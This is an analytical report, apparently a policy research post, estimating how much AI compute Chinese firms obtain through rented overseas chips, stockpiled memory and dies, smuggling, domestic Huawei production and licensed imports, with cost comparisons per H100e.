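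Judging by trade figures, 1 million may already be too low for late 2026. Parekh cites an estimate by a former National Security Council official that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were importing some $80 billion of AI chips that year. At $17,700 per H100e, $80 billion would buy about 4.5 million H100e. If a third of that served Chinese customers, one year's imports would provide them with 1.5 million. The $80 billion may double-count some servers that pass between these countries, and it may include chips that were then smuggled into China.

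Nvidia's policy shows that a third is a plausible share. The company asked its cloud partners outside China to keep Chinese customers below a cap that has ranged from 30 to 49 percent. Some providers have depended on Chinese customers even more than that. Spring alone brought in 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

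### Why the number is so uncertain

Cloud companies know how many chips each Chinese firm rents from them, but US law has not required them to report this. The Biden administration proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made them verify their customers' identities, but it never took effect. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none would answer.

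Smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, often called neoclouds, are even harder to track. ChinaTalk heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for capacity but could not find out how many neoclouds had agreed. Nvidia probably knows more than anyone about who uses its chips in Southeast Asia, but it does not have to tell the government.

Most of what is public about these rentals came out by accident. Reuters discovered Shenzhen University's use of Amazon's cloud by searching Chinese procurement documents. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock market listing, and a supporting document listed only Spring as a significant customer, so a reader would have had to know that ByteDance owned Spring.

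Researchers also have to decide how to count short rentals. If a Chinese firm rents a chip for a weekend, an American firm may rent the same chip on Monday, so it isn't part of the Chinese firm's compute in the way that a chip reserved for five years is. ChinaTalk acknowledges that American customers could use some of the compute it counts as Chinese.

### What it costs to rent an H100e

Tencent's contract with Oracle is the best guide to what a large Chinese customer pays. It comes to $14,000 a year for each chip:

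$7 billion ÷ 100,000 chips ÷ 5 years = $14,000

This is about $1.60 an hour over the 8,760 hours in a year. Downing reports an estimate that the price is 43 percent below standard H100 rental rates, which implies a standard rate of about $2.80 an hour.

The Japanese deal comes to $80,000 per chip over the whole contract, but its length is unclear. The table shows the yearly cost if the contract lasts three or five years, and the cost of the Oracle deal for two possible types of chip. All the figures assume that the customer pays for every hour of the year.

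| Price | Per chip-hour | H100e per chip | Per H100e, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard H100 rate, October 2026 | $2.80 | 1 | $24,500 |
| Tencent and Oracle, if the chips are H100s | $1.60 | 1 | $14,000 |
| Tencent in Japan, if the contract lasts three years | $3.04 | 2.5 | $10,700 |
| Tencent in Japan, if it lasts five years | $1.83 | 2.5 | $6,400 |
| Tencent and Oracle, if the chips are B200s | $1.60 | 2.5 | $5,600 |

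The last row may be wrong, because the price looks low for a B200. Over five years Oracle would collect $70,000 per chip, which has to cover the chip, its share of the server and network, the building and the electricity. With a B200, that would leave little profit. An older chip, or a mix of types, would fit this price better.

Both deals are cheap compared with the open market. Rental prices were rising in 2026, and a customer that commits to five years and 100,000 chips can expect a large discount. A university or startup that rents a few servers for a month will pay much closer to $2.80 an hour.

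Renting a million H100e at $6,000 to $14,000 each per year would cost Chinese firms $6 billion to $14 billion a year. They can afford that, since Alibaba alone spent $7.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

### Does distance rule out training?

ChinaTalk argues that Chinese firms probably cannot use their rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as data travels over a network. If so, a million rented H100e would be worth much less than a million at home. A commenter on the article disagreed and doubted that latency would be a serious problem even for serving models.

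The commenter has the better argument. Chips in a training run must exchange data constantly and very quickly, but they do this inside the data center. An engineer in Beijing only needs to send the code and training data, watch the progress and collect the finished model. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometers from Guangdong province in southern China, and light in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds. Real cables take less direct routes, but an engineer would hardly notice even twice that delay.

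Moving the data is not a serious obstacle either, because the transfers take less than a day and a training run lasts for weeks. A training set of 15 trillion tokens of text, at about 4 bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in about 13 hours. A finished model with a trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and would transfer in less than half an hour.

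Distance would be a problem if a lab spread one training run across several countries. With ordinary methods, the sites would have to exchange updates for the whole model after every training step. A step usually takes seconds, but sending 2 terabytes over the same connection would take 27 minutes. So a million H100e in dozens of data centers cannot work as one cluster, but a lab does not need them to if a single site already has tens of thousands of chips.

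Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in Southeast Asia. When the new US license rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it would probably affect the training schedule for the company's next models, which suggests that Tencent also does some of its training outside China.

A few dozen extra milliseconds hardly matter for serving models either, because a chatbot takes several seconds to write a long answer and the delay mostly affects how soon the first word appears.

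### Data rules, foreign governments and ownership

The commenter thought that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger barrier than latency. In *Nigel Cory Testimony*, a statement to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) names the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as the foundation of China's data controls. A lab can train a model abroad on public web pages without exporting anyone's personal data, but training there on Chinese users' conversations is riskier. So is serving those users from Malaysia, because their questions would have to leave China.

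Under the data rules, Chinese firms can still use rented Nvidia chips to train models and to serve customers outside China, while keeping their domestic chips for users at home. This split also suits Huawei's chips, which are much worse at training than at serving. It is hard to tell how strictly officials apply the rules to AI companies.

Dependence on foreign governments is a more serious weakness. A rented chip is available only while its owner is allowed to provide it, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working even if the smuggler is imprisoned. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) says the November 2026 rule "closes a loophole". Lau told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced compute regardless of when they had started leasing it. Suppliers can also restrict access without any change in the law, as Nvidia has done by limiting Chinese customers. A lab that rents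 compute also keeps its models and training data on someone else's machines, where a foreign court may be able to gain access to them.

Finally, renters don't get to keep the chips. After five years, Tencent will have paid Oracle $70,000 per chip, and Oracle will still own them. This may not matter much to a company, because AI chips age quickly. The A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2020, counts as only 0.32 H100e, about an eighth of a B200. Renting leaves the risk of owning outdated hardware with the cloud company. Ownership matters more to a government that worries about being cut off, since even an old A100 in Beijing will still run after a ban.

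## What does stockpiling buy, and how long does it last?

Stockpiled memory has probably let Huawei make about 1.2 million AI chips since late 2024, with the combined compute of nearly 800,000 H100s. That is somewhat more compute than all the smuggled chips in China provided at the end of 2025. Chinese firms seem to have bought over half of this memory in a single month, after Washington announced a ban but before sellers had to comply. The stock was probably gone, or nearly gone, by the end of 2026.

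### How different stocks age

A finished chip loses value as better ones appear, even though it does as much arithmetic as before. McGuire writes that the compute used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold each year since 2018. At that rate, a cluster just big enough for a frontier training run has about a quarter of the necessary compute a year later, and about 6 percent after two years. Old chips hold their value better for serving models, because a model that runs on them today will still run on them next year.

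Components such as HBM and logic dies keep well in storage, and a shortage can make them more valuable, but they are useful only while a designer still makes a chip they fit. A chipmaking machine can produce chips for years, so a stock of machines is worth much more than a stock of parts bought for the same price. But the machines need servicing, spare parts and a steady supply of chemicals, and a foreign government can order suppliers to withhold all of these.

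### Finished chips bought before bans

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion was for 100,000 A800s due that year. The A800 does as much arithmetic as the A100, so these chips would equal only about 32,000 H100e. The other $4 billion was for delivery in 2024, but the US rule of October 2023 extended export controls to the A800.

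Chinese companies also stockpiled Nvidia's H20. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter of 2025 when Washington began requiring licenses, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Chinese companies would have bought some of these chips even if they had not expected a ban. A buyer who expects a ban can stockpile only what the seller delivers in time, and Nvidia's chips were often sold out months ahead.

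### 13 million stacks of memory

HBM was easier to stockpile. The US controls of 2022 and 2023 restricted AI chips but did not restrict most sales of HBM to China, as the Washington think tank CSIS explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Huawei was already under US restrictions, but Patel and colleagues say Samsung sold HBM to other Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei.

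The December 2, 2024 rule closed this gap by restricting HBM that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. CSIS interprets this as covering HBM2E and everything newer, leaving only HBM2, which dates from 2016, for buyers who will not use it in AI chips.

Chinese firms had expected the rule. In August 2024, Asia Economy's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* cited reports that they had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year, and that China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales in the first half. Samsung had its own reason to sell, because it had won little business from Western AI chip designers.

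Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly. About 7 million of those went to China between December 2 and December 31, the deadline for sellers to comply in full. Other suppliers and channels bring the total to 13 million. These numbers come from one research firm, and most later estimates, including Epoch AI's, build on them.

The memory was cheap for what it made possible. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million stacks at more than $1 billion. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, a 16-gigabyte stack costs $240, so all 13 million would have cost about $3.1 billion.

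### How quickly Huawei used it

Epoch AI publishes the inputs for its estimate of how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026, so the calculation is easy to follow:

1. Huawei gets 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. An Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes of memory, which is four stacks, and a 910C has 128 gigabytes, which is eight. Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025, and these contain about 6.1 million stacks.
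3. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, Huawei used 6.1 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 7.6 million stacks.
4. This leaves 2.8 million stacks. With the same packaging losses, they are enough for 2.8 million × 0.8 ÷ 8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

Huawei's share and the packaging yield are both assumptions. The table shows how many 910Cs the remaining memory could supply if they were different.

| Huawei's share of the stacks | 70% yield | 80% yield | 90% yield |
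|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 36,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 150,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 264,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |

Changing either assumption in Epoch AI's estimate by ten percentage points moves the result by 130,000 chips, or almost half, because the result is a small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei got only 60 percent of the stacks, it would have had almost nothing left.

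The result also depends on how many chips Huawei had already made. McGuire's central estimate for 2025 is 400,000 910Cs. If that is right, Huawei used much less memory than Epoch AI estimates, and had enough left for about 490,000 more 910Cs. So a low estimate of Huawei's output in 2025 is a reason to expect more in 2026, provided the 13 million memory stacks existed.

The starting date is also a problem. Epoch AI subtracts only the memory that Huawei used from late 2024 onward, but some of the 13 million stacks may have gone into chips earlier that year. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all of these drew on Huawei's 10.4 million stacks, they would have used about 9.8 million by the end of 2025, leaving enough for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. This may be why Patel and colleagues expected China to run out of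 foreign HBM by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects the stock to last into 2026.

HBM smuggled in 2025 added to the stock, leaving enough for about 430,000 910Cs by Epoch AI's estimate. If Huawei kept making 910Cs at the 2025 rate of 610,000 a year, the memory would have lasted about eight and a half months, until mid-September 2026. Huawei could have made the memory last longer by building fewer 910Cs, but in Epoch AI's model, Huawei still uses up the stock before the end of 2026.

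Huawei could not simply save the old memory for its newer chips. The smaller version of the Ascend 950DT takes four 24-gigabyte stacks, but most of the stockpile is 16-gigabyte HBM2E, which is also too slow for that chip. Huawei therefore kept using the stock to make the 910C, which needs much larger logic dies that Huawei had also stockpiled.

### The dies from TSMC

In the fall of 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2025) cites Reuters sources who said the die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC made nearly 3 million of these dies and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied any business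 relationship with Huawei.

This is the main known case of proxy fabrication. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) values the wafers at about $500 million, or roughly $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies. The two dies in a 910C therefore cost Huawei about $350. Made at SMIC, they would cost about $2,400 even at a wafer price of $17,000, because a wafer yields only seven 910Cs at the defect rate assumed earlier.

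The stockpiled dies and memory were enough for about the same number of chips. Ignoring packaging losses, 2.9 million dies are enough for 1.45 million 910Cs, and 13 million stacks of HBM are enough for 1.6 million. Huawei also had dies from SMIC, so memory was likely to run out first.

The TSMC dies lasted well beyond the end of the orders. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after TechInsights' discovery, but a year later TechInsights took apart Huawei's 910C and again found TSMC dies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The HBM in those chips was an older type, which fits the account of the memory stockpile.

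In November 2024, the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips made on 7 nm or better processes that could be used for AI. In January 2025, it put Sophgo on the Entity List, its list of restricted companies, and published a rule for chip factories, described in BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025). Under this rule, a factory needs a license to export certain advanced chips unless an approved designer vouches for them or the company that packages them counts their transistors. The packaging company must be approved or be a chip factory outside the restricted countries. The count can expose a front company that lies about a chip's purpose, because an AI chip needs tens of billions of transistors.

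Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because US law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Patel, Nishball and Xie wrote in the same month that TSMC was already being fined. According to Claims Journal, however, the government had taken no public action against TSMC, which said it was cooperating and was committed to obeying the law.

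It is unclear whether proxy fabrication has stopped. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has kept using shell companies to get network switches and data center processors from TSMC, and that it is stockpiling the switches. They also mention a rumor, which they could not verify, that Huawei still gets AI chip wafers this way. TSMC admits that it cannot guarantee where its chips go, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up*.

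Under a US rule of November 2026, chip factories can no longer rely on the specifications that customers give them. TSMC reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers in response (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). The rule makes it harder for front companies to get chips made, but it also affects Chinese companies that order ordinary chips for phones, televisions and cars.

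### Stockpiling machines

Stockpiles of chipmaking machines are harder to measure because there is no public count of how many are in storage and how many are running. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT bought several years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the Entity List. It was never listed, and it can use the machines to expand HBM production. Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own factories.

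Differences between countries' export rules give buyers extra time. When the United States restricts a machine, it usually exempts Japanese and Dutch suppliers and expects their governments to pass similar rules. Patel and colleagues say those rules often come six months later, or never. In the meantime, Chinese factories can place rush orders with Japanese companies, many of which get well over 40 percent of their revenue from China. China still gets the equipment, but American suppliers lose the sales.

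The December 2024 controls added machines that help with multipatterning, and US officials told CSIS that this would matter most once allies did the same. Machines that China already owns are harder to restrict. But Patel, Nishball and Xie list servicing and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, among the things SMIC's expansion depends on. If foreign suppliers cut these off, SMIC's output could fall even if it kept all its machines.

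### What a month's notice was worth

Announcing a control before it applies gives buyers time to stockpile, as happened with HBM. If Huawei got 80 percent of the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024, and 80 percent of its packages worked, those stacks were enough for 560,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is about 430,000 H100e, or nearly half of what Huawei will probably make in 2026.

A ban that took effect the day it was announced would have prevented most of these sales, but not those made before the announcement. By then, Samsung had sold China about 4.4 million stacks. Patel and colleagues blame the US government and the press for signaling the controls months in advance.

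A short delay before companies must comply with a rule does much less harm when the goods have to be made to order. The rule for chip factories took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply by January 31, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). A front company could not have gained much from those two weeks, because a new wafer takes months to make and the Commerce Department had already told TSMC to stop. But Samsung could apparently ship millions of stacks within weeks, probably because it already had many in stock. Customers cannot store rented compute, but they can reserve it, and Chinese firms rushed to do so abroad in November 2026.

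Governments have good reasons to give notice. Exporters need time to check their contracts, and a US ban alone may send buyers to suppliers in other countries. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said she had to work with allies for this reason. Those talks take months and involve many people, so the companies that a control targets tend to hear about it in advance. Governments could reduce the damage by freezing shipments of goods already in stock while they discuss the details of a rule.

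### After the stock runs out

Without the stockpile, China's supply of HBM is limited to what its own factories make and what smugglers bring in. Huawei has already moved half of its planned 2026 output to a chip that probably does not need HBM. CXMT, the main prospective HBM supplier for the rest, planned to start limited HBM3E production by the end of 2026. It had sent Chinese chip designers two versions to test, one meant to improve yields. Popa reports this memory will probably cost more than comparable foreign products.

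Foreign memory has become very expensive in China. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan 2026), a Shenzhen broker told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 in November 2026, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks in a 950DT would cost about $16,000, more than the whole chip cost in the most expensive case worked out earlier, which assumed memory at three times the international price. One broker's price may not be typical, and the report gave no volumes, but the price is consistent with the shortage other sources describe.

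Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is correct, Huawei does not expect Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to make up the shortage soon, and the customers it asked to find memory now bear the cost and legal risk of doing so.

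## Which route gives the most compute for the money?

Until the spring of 2026, a smuggled Nvidia chip gave a Chinese buyer more compute per dollar than Huawei's newest HBM chip, even after the smugglers' markup. Gray-market prices then rose so much that by the fall the Huawei chip was probably the better buy. Renting abroad on a long contract usually cost less than buying either chip. Every route reaches a physical or legal limit before it becomes unaffordable, so price alone doesn't determine which routes a state uses.

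### The price of an H100e

Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, which is half an H100e, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which is about 2.3:

- Ascend 950DT: $20,000 ÷ 0.5 = $40,000 per H100e
- B300 at Nvidia's price: $40,000 ÷ 2.3 ≈ $17,400 per H100e
- B300 at 1.5 to 2 times that price: about $26,000 to $35,000 per H100e

At the markups typical up to 2025, a smuggled B300 was therefore 13 to 35 percent cheaper per H100e than a 950DT.

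Memory bandwidth often matters more for serving models, so the table also gives each chip's price per gigabyte per second (GB/s) of bandwidth. The H20's price of about $12,000 is Epoch AI's estimate of the value of China's H20 imports, almost $18 billion, divided by ChinaTalk's count of 1.5 million chips.

| Chip | Price | Per H100e | Per GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, Nvidia's price | $40,000 | $17,400 | $5.00 |
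| B300, smuggled, 1.5 to 2 times | $60,000 to $80,000 | $26,000 to $35,000 | $7.50 to $10.00 |
| Ascend 950DT, assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 | $5.00 |
| Ascend 950DT, quoted in September 2026 | $37,000 | $74,000 | $9.25 |
| Ascend 950PR, early 2026 | $12,000 | $24,000 | $7.50 |
| Ascend 910C, assumed price | $20,000 | $26,000 | $6.25 |
| H20, licensed | $12,000 | $80,000 | $3.00 |

The B300 and the Ascend 950DT both cost $5 per GB/s of bandwidth, so any markup on the B300 makes the Ascend cheaper for serving models. At the price Huawei quoted in September, however, most of that advantage disappears.

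Of the chips in the table, the H20 has the most expensive arithmetic and the cheapest bandwidth. Chinese companies bought 1.5 million of them, partly because they could not lawfully buy anything stronger, but also because the H20 was a good deal for serving models. The 950PR's arithmetic costs less than a smuggled B300's, but its slow memory limits it mostly to processing prompts.

### When the Ascend becomes cheaper

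The markup on smuggled chips rose well above 1.5 to 2 times during 2026. A server with B300 chips leaves the factory at about $550,000, according to *倒卖B300*, an account of the Shenzhen gray market in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志. Traders said that one in stock in Shenzhen cost 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April, more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million on October 10. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, those prices were 1.5 to 1.9 times the factory price in April, about 4.1 times in September and about 4.6 times in October. In late November, Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million, or five to six times the US price.

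The next table shows how high the markup has to be before the 950DT is cheaper than a smuggled B300.

| What the buyer needs | 950DT at $20,000 | 950DT at $37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | Any markup | 1.9 |
| 8-bit arithmetic (H100e) | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 3.4 | 6.2 |

By October, the 950DT was the cheaper source of 8-bit arithmetic, even at Huawei's higher price. For 4-bit arithmetic, which the B300 does unusually fast, a smuggled B300 was still slightly better value in November than a 950DT at that higher price.

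In September, the smuggled B300 and Huawei's 950DT cost almost the same for 8-bit work. The B300 cost about $71,000 per H100e at a markup of 4.1, and the 950DT cost $74,000 at Huawei's quoted price. Prices would converge like this if buyers treated the chips as substitutes and Huawei charged as much as buyers would pay. The similarity may also be a coincidence, since the people who described Huawei's price increase attributed it to the cost of memory.

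Two other assumptions favor the Ascend and could reverse the order again. One is that it delivers its rated performance. If the 950DT fell as far short of its rating as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, its arithmetic would cost about a quarter more, and every threshold in that row would also rise.

The other assumption is that the rest of the server costs nothing. Eight B300s at $40,000 each come to $320,000, so the rest of a $550,000 server costs $230,000, or $12,500 per H100e. If eight Ascend 950DTs needed equally expensive equipment around them, it would add $57,500 per H100e, because the chips are much less powerful. The total at Huawei's September price would be about $132,000 per H100e, close to the $138,000 that a smuggled B300 server cost in October. This probably overstates the Ascend's disadvantage, since weaker chips can use cheaper network parts, but comparing chip prices alone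 understates it.

Asking prices also overstate what buyers pay. 财经杂志 followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s without completing a sale. One supposed buyer sent fake payment records to prove he had the money, and one owner would sell a server in stock only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. When so few offers are real, the highest quotes are a poor guide to the typical price. But they suggest that chips had become hard to find, which was not true a year earlier.

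Older chips offered cheaper compute on the gray market. In June, five-year-old A100 servers sold for up to $82,000, about three times their earlier price, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). If a server holds eight A100s, that price is about $32,000 per H100e, well below the $45,000 to $57,000 per H100e for a B300 server in April. But a buyer needs seven A100 servers to match the compute of one B300 server, and they use much more electricity.

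### Renting over a chip's useful life

Large customers seem to pay $6,000 to $14,000 a year for each rented H100e, or $30,000 to $70,000 over five years. Unlike a chip's price, the rent covers the server, building and power. The low end could be about $4,600 a year if Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan lasts seven years, like the longest Southeast Asian contracts that the Carnegie Endowment describes.

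A smuggled B300 server cost $45,000 to $57,000 per H100e in April, plus about $3,500 for five years of electricity and a share of the building. Renting at $6,000 a year was clearly cheaper. Renting at $14,000 a year cost slightly more in total, but the customer spreads the payments over five years. At 10 percent interest, those payments are worth about $53,000 today, so renting at that price and smuggling cost roughly the same.

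By October, renting was cheaper in almost every case. A customer paying $14,000 a year would take ten years to spend as much as the smuggled server cost. Even at the open-market rate of about $24,500 a year, it would take nearly six years.

The result depends on how long the chips stay useful and what they are worth afterward. Most companies expect old chips to lose nearly all their value, but the A100 servers tripled in price at five years old. If controls keep new chips scarce, an owner can sell or keep using hardware that a renter has to give back. A buyer who expects old chips to rise in price again should be willing to pay more to own them.

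### What a chip costs the country

A firm that buys a 950DT pays Huawei's price, but much of that money stays in China as Huawei's profit. The cost to the country is only the cost of making the chip. In the earlier example, this was $5,250 to $12,350 per 950DT, or about $10,500 to $25,000 per H100e, before design and software costs. On this measure, making chips at home is cheaper than smuggling them, even at the low markups of 2025.

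Chips made from the stockpile are cheaper still. The two TSMC dies in an Ascend 910C cost Huawei about $350, and eight stacks of memory at $240 each cost $1,920. With packaging, testing and the same losses as in that example, the chip costs about $4,500, or $6,000 per H100e. This is by far the cheapest route, but Huawei cannot repeat the purchase because sellers now need a license to ship the memory.

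### The routes side by side

The costs for domestic and smuggled chips in this table leave out servers, buildings and power. The volume for remote access is the compute in use at one time, while the other volumes are yearly additions. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 has a 90 percent range of 189,000 to 1.3 million H100e.

| Route | Cost per H100e | Volume (H100e) | Speed | Quality | Who can cut it off |
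|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | $24,000 to $74,000 to buy; $10,500 to $25,000 to make a 950DT | About 1.1 million in 2026 | Months for a batch, years for a factory | Adequate for serving, poor for training | Foreign makers of machines and memory, and their governments |
| Smuggling | $26,000 to $35,000 through 2025; $80,000 to $104,000 at fall 2026 asking prices | About 480,000 in 2025 | Weeks for a few servers; unpredictable for thousands | Strong chips, small lots, no repairs by Nvidia | US and transit-country authorities; Nvidia and server makers |
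| Remote access | $6,000 to $14,000 a year, all included | 670,000 to 1 million in early 2026 | Immediate if the chips are running; longer for a new site | New chips in large clusters | The US, the host country or the owner of the chips |
| Stockpiles | About $6,000 to make a 910C from stored parts | About 330,000 in 2026, also counted as domestic | Immediate for chips, months for parts | Old designs | Nobody, once the goods arrive |
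| Licensed imports | About $30,000 for an H200 | About 40,000 in the year to November 2026 | Slow: a license and a laboratory test | Strong chips with normal support | Washington or Beijing |

The H200 price is an assumption, and so few H200s have arrived that the volume is better evidence about politics than about supply. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes small, tightly controlled shipments in September.

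Private companies can close a route before courts or legislatures do. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-export from the United States is the largest source of diverted chips. If so, US authorities could do more against smuggling at their own ports than the attention to Malaysia and Singapore suggests.

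### How much each route has supplied

ChinaTalk's count, which runs to roughly the end of 2025, is the only public one that covers every route except stockpiles:

| Route | H100e | 90 percent range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
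| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Licensed imports are the best documented source of compute, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. H20s provide almost half of the compute from these imports. Another quarter comes from H800s, which Chinese companies could buy for only about a year.

The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were far too high or all four were far too low, so the range is too wide if their errors are independent. But ChinaTalk's range for remote access is probably too narrow, so the two mistakes partly cancel out.

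ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on the compute that Chinese labs would need, also came to about 2.8 million, though it involved a lot of guesswork. A reader of the article suggested another possible check, using a Chinese official's statement that the country's AI compute had reached 1.59 million petaflops by the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If the figure is for 16-bit operations, as Chinese official figures usually are, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000. It is also unclear whether officials count smuggled chips.

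In November 2026, Grunewald judged that smuggled and rented chips probably made up almost half of China's compute. ChinaTalk's figures give 52 percent. Replacing its estimate of rented compute with the 670,000 that King considers likely lowers the share to 45 percent, and also using Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling raises it to 49 percent. Several estimates of the share at the end of 2025 are therefore close to half, though they are not fully independent.

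Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, measured by rated performance, after official Nvidia exports paused. In ChinaTalk's cumulative count, Huawei supplied about 700,000 H100e, compared with 440,000 from licensed Nvidia chips. Adding smuggled chips brings Nvidia's total to about 890,000, which is more than Huawei's even without the chips that Chinese firms rent.

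### How a state that ignores money would choose

A company with a fixed budget uses the cheapest route first and turns to the next only when the first runs out. A state that ignores money uses every route until something other than price limits how much compute it can get.

China could afford to use all three routes, even at high prices for each. If it made 1.1 million H100e at $25,000 each, bought 500,000 smuggled ones at $100,000 each and rented a million at $14,000 each per year, the bill would be about $92 billion. That is a huge sum for the chip industry but less than half a percent of China's yearly economic output of around $20 trillion.

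The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits domestic production, so another billion dollars for SMIC would add few finished chips in the near term. Smuggling is limited by how many chips middlemen can divert, and renting by what the law allows. Money can ease some of these limits, since a higher gray-market price encourages more people to smuggle and a subsidy can persuade a memory maker to switch to HBM. But these effects are slow or uncertain, so a state with money to spare will often be unable to buy more compute.

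A state under export controls also cares about how long each route will last. If a foreign government has a one-in-five chance of ending a rental contract each year, the contract has only about a one-in-three chance of lasting five years. The renter stops paying when the service ends, so it may not lose much money, but it loses the compute, possibly during a crisis, when no other supplier can replace it. A factory at home can keep making chips as long as it has the machines and materials.

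The state has good reason to pay extra for domestic chips, but it should keep using the other routes to give domestic factories time to grow. It should use the vulnerable routes most heavily while they are open, and buy early whatever it can store. Patel and colleagues believe that Beijing wants control over every layer of the technology, "from silicon to tokens", which would justify paying for factories that lose money for years.

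Beijing's treatment of the H200 does not fit this strategy well. According to King, US licenses reportedly allow up to 75,000 of these chips per customer. Four large customers buying the maximum would get 300,000 H100e, about a third of Huawei's output for 2026, for roughly $9 billion. A state that wanted as much compute as possible would have allowed the imports. Yet in August 2026 TrendForce still found it highly uncertain whether H200 shipments would reach China.

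Beijing is usually said to have turned away H200s to protect demand for domestic chips, which is why IFP concludes that American sales would barely slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. In the short run, protection does little for Huawei, which cannot make enough chips for its existing customers. Each H200 that Beijing turned away therefore probably reduced China's compute without gaining Huawei a sale. The policy makes more sense over several years. Developers without H200s must improve Huawei's software, and a memory maker is more willing to convert its factories if it knows that buyers cannot switch back to Nvidia. Beijing may also have wanted to look less dependent in trade talks. These benefits are hard to measure, but the loss of compute is fairly clear.

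### Where the routes compete and where they help each other

Adding up the most compute each route could provide overstates what a state can get, because some routes draw on the same supply. Smuggling and renting both depend on Nvidia servers in places like Malaysia. A server there can be rented to a Chinese customer over a network or smuggled into China, but not both. A halt in shipments to the region therefore hurts both routes.

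Chips can also move from one route to the other. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s came up for resale after the US rule on remote access in November 2026, and one vendor said the rule had caused the surge. Nanos and colleagues describe data center operators with Chinese tenants trying to sell their chips. Some of these chips may end up in China, but Chinese buyers may not get all of them, since a Shenzhen vendor said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

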